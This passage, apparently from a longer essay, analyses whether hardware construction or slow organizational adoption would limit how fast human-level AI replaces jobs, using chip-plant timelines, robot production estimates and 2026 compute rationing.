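| Permits and site preparation | Applications, reports, site plans | Comment periods, hearings, earthworks | 50% | 12 | 7.2 |
| Building | Detailed design, ordering, scheduling | Curing concrete, erecting steel, fitting clean rooms | 25% | 18 | 14.4 |
| Machine installation | Tuning machines, finding faults | Machine delivery, qualification runs | 50% | 12 | 7.2 |
| Packaging chips and installing them in a data center | Logistics, software setup | Processing, shipping, cabling | 25% | 6 | 4.8 |
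| Ramp-up to full output | Finding the causes of defects | Running test batches | 50% | 18 | 10.8 |
| Total | | | 41% | 66 | 44.4 |

The first chips would run after 2.8 years instead of four, and the plant would reach full output after 3.7 years instead of 5.5. Infinitely fast AI would save only about five more months. A larger p would save much more time. If AI could speed up three quarters of every stage, the plant would reach full output after 2.2 years.

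More thinking can't shorten some of the slow steps. Concrete usually needs about four weeks to reach its design strength. A qualification run takes weeks even if nothing goes wrong, because a batch of silicon wafers has to pass through every step of the process before anyone can measure the result. AI might choose better settings and so need fewer runs, but each run would take as long as before.

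AI's effect on permitting time is harder to judge. AI can draft an environmental report quickly, but it cannot shorten a legally fixed comment period or make a court hear a case sooner. It also makes objections easier to write. Oracle's campus in New Mexico drew roughly 7,000 public comments, and opponents using AI could send far more, with better legal arguments. A government could change the rules to speed up construction, with or without AI.

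In the main example, reducing the lead time from 4 to 2.8 years shortens the deployment gap only from 4.9 to 4.3 years, because earlier orders keep arriving. Before any new plant opens, AI could also raise yield, the share of chips that work, at existing plants. Raising yield from 70% to 85% would give 21% more working chips from the same wafers, equal to about two months of growth at 3.4-fold a year.

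How long a power plant takes to build depends more on the order of the stages than on the amount of work. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to construct, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a developer orders gas turbines today and they arrive in 3.5 years, the middle of the current range. Meanwhile, permits and design take 12 months, and the foundations and buildings another 18. The site is ready after 30 months, then sits idle for 12 more until the turbines arrive. Installing and testing them takes nine months, so the plant produces power after 51 months.

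If AI speeds up the permits and buildings as it did for the chip plant, the site is ready after about 22 months, but the turbines still arrive in month 42, so only faster installation and testing would shorten the project. If AI does a third of that work five times as fast, installation and testing take 6.6 months instead of 9, and the whole project takes 48.6 months instead of 51.

Most of the wait for turbines is time spent in a queue. If the turbine maker could immediately raise its output by half, a 42-month queue would shrink to 28 months, and the plant would produce power after about 35 months. That would save far more time than all the improvements at the site. AI would therefore help more in the turbine maker's factories than on the developer's project, although a big increase in output would probably require new machines and buildings, which have their own lead times.

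### What robots can do now

If AI only gives instructions, people still have to pour concrete and bolt machines to the floor. Robots could do this work at night and in places with too few builders, but their current abilities are uneven.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a model for controlling robots (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Its most realistic test took place on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots made by Apptronik picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in containers, succeeding 96% of the time (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026). One AI model kept track of the overall task, while another moved the arms and hands. The companies call the project a proof of concept and, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), have not disclosed how long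 the trial lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was moving.

A success rate of 96% is good for sorting brackets but poor for a long series of dependent steps. If each step succeeds 96% of the time and nobody corrects the failures, a series of 20 succeeds only 44% of the time. If the robot notices every failure and can retry once with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 97%. Noticing and repairing mistakes may therefore matter more in construction than a higher success rate on the first attempt. After some mistakes, such as dropping an expensive part, the robot can't try again.

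Robots are improving quickly at some tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Google's new model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, while the earlier model never succeeded. The success rate rose from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup and from zero to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. But similar tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot using a previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time. Most construction work is the harder kind of task, in which parts have to fit together.

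General-purpose language models can control robots too, and according to Binder they already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests them on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since such jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. Binder also says the hardware has been good enough for a long time. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century.

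A simulation leaves out worn joints, mud and bad weather, and the Mercedes trial took place indoors with a small set of parts. None of these tests measured how many months robots could save on a building site or in a chip plant. They show that robots can do some factory tasks reliably enough to try on a real production line, but building a factory would require much more.

### Robots need factories too

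Even if AI could control robots perfectly on the arrival date, there would be few robots to control. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies can instead convert car plants in six to ten months. The supply of parts also limits production. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Even if robot makers got the entire world supply of some types of reducer, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

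Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build robots.

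Those omissions make the numbers too low for a world with human-level AI, though perhaps not by much in the first two years. People would have to build many robots in the ordinary way before robots could help build more. AI could help sooner with the gears, which are much easier to make than chips because reducer factories work to tolerances of micrometers instead of nanometers and do not need clean rooms.

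Politics could make robots scarcer in some countries than these totals suggest. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, and many of the robots that might run Google's software come from China. Under such a ban, American chip plants might have to wait for robots from the countries where robot factories take longest to build.

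Robots would also compete with office work and AI research for the chips available on the arrival date. If controlling a robot takes as much computing power as running one AI worker, a million robots would need all the chips that run AI workers in the main example. Smaller models may be enough for routine movements, but they would still use some of those chips.

A more basic objection is that some tasks may resist automation and hold back the rest. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. In Latham-Proença's formula for partial automation, growth likewise falls only slightly, from 18% to 16.7%, if machines take over 95% of the work that people do at the start, but it falls to 12.1% at 75% and 7.7% at 50%.

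Binder's reply applies when extra people can do the remaining task, but not when the plant simply has to wait. A thousand extra engineers cannot make one qualification run finish sooner, although they could prepare many plants for runs at the same time. An economy can therefore expand quickly even though each plant takes years, if investors start many plants before the first ones have proved profitable. This is why Binder can include construction delays and still find rapid growth, while a buyer who needs a particular plant gains much less from the extra people.

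Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* is more skeptical. It argues that progress in chip research and robotics will probably be limited by how fast researchers can run experiments, and it forecasts that AI will add only 3% to 9% a year to economic growth in the near future. The argument about experiments is strong for new chip designs and better robots. It matters less for building more plants of an existing kind, and Binder's calculation assumes no new technology.

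Regulation could also block robots that work well. Binder thinks competition would defeat most bans, because a state that refused robot factories would lose them to its neighbors. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder puts the doubling time at roughly a year even with heavy regulation. Chip plants are harder to move, though, because they depend on trained staff and suppliers, and TSMC's most advanced plants are concentrated in Taiwan.

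AI would probably shorten construction well before robots did. Suppose human-level AI arrives at the end of 2027 and a company immediately orders an American chip plant. With the AI help assumed in the table, the building is finished in autumn 2029. By then, most of the new robot factories have only recently opened or are still under construction in the West. The first chips run in autumn 2030. Robots would come too late for most of the heavy work on this plant but in time for the next one. If they did half the building work on that next plant three times as fast, by working around the clock instead of a single shift, they would save almost five more months.

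*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) allows for such differences by giving separate time lags to three feedback loops: AI improving software, AI improving chip technology, and AI producing more chips. Building chip plants is part of the last loop, which is the slowest. GATE leaves the effect out, and Greenblatt has criticized it for this.

Binder's simulation of the transition has a similar delay at the start. Investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods become more expensive at first, and factories may even hire more people. Machine tools are scarce, as they were in American aircraft production during the Second World War. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, and then two years to double again.

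## Whether hardware or slow adoption sets the pace of labor substitution

Faster hardware construction brings labor substitution forward only if employers are waiting for hardware. They may instead be waiting for something like a regulator's approval or staff who know how to check the AI's work.

### Delays side by side and in sequence

Suppose a hospital group wants AI to write its radiology reports. On the arrival date, it orders computing capacity, which takes two years to be delivered, and applies for regulatory approval, which takes five. The two delays overlap, so the hospitals wait only as long as the longer one, five years. Getting the chips a year sooner would not shorten the wait.

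If the regulator instead demands a four-year trial on the hospitals' own system, the trial can't start until the chips arrive. The delays then run in sequence and total six years, so getting the chips a month earlier shortens the total by a month.

Most employers would face a mixture. Let H be the wait for hardware, A the preparation an employer can do in the meantime, and B the work that can only start once the AI is running, such as supervised trials. Then

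gap = the longer of H and A, plus B

In the main example, H is 4.4 years. If A is three years and B is two, the gap is 6.4 years, and faster construction would shorten it. If A is six years and B is still two, the gap is eight years, and the 4.4-year hardware delay has no effect on it.

A forecaster who is unsure of both delays will underestimate the average gap by taking the longer of the two average delays. Suppose hardware takes one or seven years and adoption takes two or six, with all four combinations equally likely. Each delay averages four years, but the longer of the two is 2, 6, 7 or 7 years, which averages 5.5.

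### Three years for capability, ten for use

Davidson expects AI's capabilities to go from 20% to full automation in about three years. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a guess of ten years for actual use to go from 20% to more than 95%, assuming that the AI does what people intend.

Davidson gives three reasons to expect slow adoption, none of which involves a shortage of chips. The first is that computers and the internet took decades to affect economic growth noticeably. The second is that workers and organizations that AI could replace will try to block it. The third is that people will hesitate to let AI make nearly all decisions, even with strong evidence that it is safe, partly because they will find it creepy.

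Davidson is not confident in the guess and gives arguments against it. A developer may prefer to use its best AI for research instead of selling it. Once that research stops producing enough progress, the developer would release a far more capable AI, and use could spread extremely fast. Such an AI might also overcome barriers to its own adoption, for instance by honestly persuading regulators that it could cure diseases if they allowed wider use. Davidson expects AI research itself to adopt new capabilities with little delay, because developers want the help and regulators are less likely to interfere. A sudden release would also concentrate demand for hardware in a short period, making a chip shortage more likely than if use spread gradually.

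If the three-year and ten-year periods start at the same time, use reaches 95% seven years after AI becomes able to do everything. In those seven years, hardware capacity would grow about 5,000-fold if it grew 3.4-fold a year, or 340-fold if it grew 2.3-fold a year, the upper end of what past industrial expansions support. A hardware shortfall smaller than these factors would not change the date when use reaches 95%.

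Hardware delays could still affect the years before full substitution. The table assumes that full substitution takes a billion AI workers, that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, and that the share of jobs employers are ready to hand over rises in a straight line between Davidson's two endpoints. Each year, the share of jobs AI does is the smaller of the share employers are ready to hand over and the share the hardware can cover.

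| Years after arrival | Share employers are ready to hand over | Share AI does if the shortfall factor is 10 | Share AI does if it is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 34% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 58% | 58% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 45% |
| 6 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 7 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Both cases end in year seven, but with a shortfall factor of 1,000, hardware limits the pace of substitution for the first five and a half years. A forecast of the end date alone would not show this. Workers would notice little for four years, and then AI would take three quarters of all jobs in the next two. The table exaggerates the early shortage, because employers would run simpler tasks on cheaper models, but a long shortage would make the eventual change more abrupt.

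### Human and organizational change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in capabilities. Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. Trials follow discovery, so if AI cut discovery from four years to one and trials still took seven, a new drug would take eight years instead of eleven, and extra computing power could not bring the total below seven.

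They do not treat such barriers as fixed. They ask whether simulations could replace part of a drug trial, and they criticize people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had argued at greater length that adoption is slow, with the use of AI in safety-critical work lagging decades behind its invention.

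They compare the pace of change in organizations with that of AI's capabilities, but not with the growth of the chip supply. A lag of decades in hospitals would outlast almost any hardware delay. In an office that could reorganize within two years, the hardware delay from a shortfall factor of 1,000 would last longer than the reorganization.

Adoption seems incomplete even among programmers. Only about 47% of developers used AI every day in a 2025 Stack Overflow survey that Epoch AI cites. Large firms also have to train people to use it. The accounting firm PwC plans to extend Anthropic's tools towards a workforce of hundreds of thousands, and is training and certifying 30,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Neither figure measures how many jobs AI has replaced. The developers who use AI daily are still employed, and some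 of the others may have found that it can't do the work.

That last possibility is easy to confuse with slow adoption. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. An employer who keeps people on open-ended work may therefore be waiting for better AI. In that case, AI that can do the work has not yet arrived, so the deployment gap has not begun.

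### Rationing in 2026

Some customers already want more AI than providers can supply. Around March 2026, Google told Meta that it could not provide all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy. The shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, and Meta encouraged its staff to use fewer tokens. This account comes from Reuters' *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026), which relays unnamed sources that Reuters could not verify. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did say publicly that a lack of computing power slowed the growth of Google's cloud business in the first quarter. The cloud unit's backlog of orders had almost doubled in three months.

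The Meta case also shows that each delay can lengthen the other. A company learns how to reorganize around AI by running projects, so a chip shortage can postpone adoption. Slow adoption, in turn, reduces the revenue that pays for new data centers.

TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) reports that from 26 March, Anthropic rationed its subscribers by making their five-hour allowances run out faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, while leaving weekly allowances the same. An Anthropic engineer expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, and advised them to move heavy background jobs to other hours. The shortage was therefore worst in 30 of the week's 168 hours, and would have affected AI workers that could work at night less. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that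 trouble meeting developers' needs had also pushed Anthropic towards charging by usage.

Events in May are better evidence that hardware had been the limit. That month, Anthropic rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips available within a month. On the day it announced the deal, it doubled the five-hour allowances on its paid plans for Claude Code, its programming tool, and stopped reducing individual subscribers' allowances at peak hours. Anthropic credited the changes to this deal and other recent ones. If customers had been slow to find uses for AI, Anthropic would have had no reason to ration usage in March or pay for so many chips in May.

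But the deal moved existing chips from one company to another. It shows a shortage at Anthropic, but is only weak evidence of a worldwide one. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers processed a total of about 5 billion tokens a second. The newest Nvidia chips alone could have handled that load if requests were short or medium in length.

In October, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Quotas that annoy paying customers are more convincing evidence of a shortage than remarks to analysts.

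By the end of November, there were also signs of oversupply. Brokers told The Information (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*) that some AI startups were quietly trying to get rid of capacity they had rented. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic was handing chips back and that SpaceX had cut the rent for its Blackwell chips by almost 30%. These signs could have other causes. Parekh expects curbs on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips abroad to free some capacity for American companies, and Anthropic had announced in April that it would get nearly a gigawatt of new capacity from Amazon by the end of the year. If rents keep falling through 2027, the case that hardware limits current use will be much weaker.

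### What a shortage means for an employer

In a shortage, some buyers could still get AI by paying more than the current price. Epoch AI puts the price of a million output tokens at $4 for Kimi K2.6 and about $30 for GPT-5.5. If a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million output tokens, GPT-5.5 costs $24 to $240 a day, not counting input tokens. A worker paid $30 an hour costs $240 for an eight-hour day. At the low end of the token range, an employer replacing that worker could pay ten times the current price and break even, and so could outbid people who use AI for less valuable things. At the high end, the employer would lose money by paying any more than the current price.

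The rationing of AI subscribers in 2026 is poor evidence that a hardware shortage would protect jobs. A shortage would do so when employers have to outbid each other for AI, which happens only if the AI can do whole jobs and the shortage is large.

Even with enough chips and willing employers, a model can be unavailable because a government restricts it or its developer considers it unsafe. In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Hardware construction continues during such delays. If a developer held back the first human-level AI for two years while capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, a shortfall factor of 1,000 would drop below 90 before anyone outside the company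 could use the model.

### Work that would meet each limit first

Hardware would run short first where many agents run for long periods. A million coding agents, each writing 35 tokens a second with 128,000 tokens in context, would need about 3,400 of the 48,000 racks in Epoch AI's study, or fewer if the chips reuse stored results. Software companies can deploy such agents without a regulator's approval, and many of their programmers already use AI. AI research is similar, but its experiments also need the same chips.

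Radiology is at the other extreme. If a country takes 100 million scans a year, and the AI writes 1,000 tokens per report and makes 20 attempts at each one to catch mistakes, it would need about 63,000 tokens a second, a sixth of what one GB200 rack can deliver on short requests. Hospitals would have enough hardware long before they had settled who is liable for a missed tumor. Court rulings and decisions on welfare claims also require little computation and a lot of caution.

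Several kinds of data could distinguish the two limits in work that lies between these extremes.

| Measurement | If hardware is the limit | If adoption is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for a chip of a given type | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Share of time that inference chips are busy | High, even at night | Low outside peak hours |
| Use in the weeks after a provider raises its quotas | Jumps | Hardly changes |
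| Paid accounts that employees rarely use | Few | Many |
| Jobs that AI replaces first | Those with the highest pay per unit of computation | Those with the fewest rules and the simplest handover |

Chip rents are the easiest of these to track, but they also respond to new chip designs and export rules. Quota changes give a cleaner test, because a provider can compare customers who had been hitting the limit with those who had not. Providers have these records but rarely publish them.

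Comparing new firms with old ones in the same industry would also help show whether hardware or slow adoption sets the pace. Both pay the same price for tokens and face the same quotas, so a shortage of chips should hold them back about equally. If new insurers handled claims with a tenth of the staff while established ones changed little, the cause would have to be how the older firms are organized.
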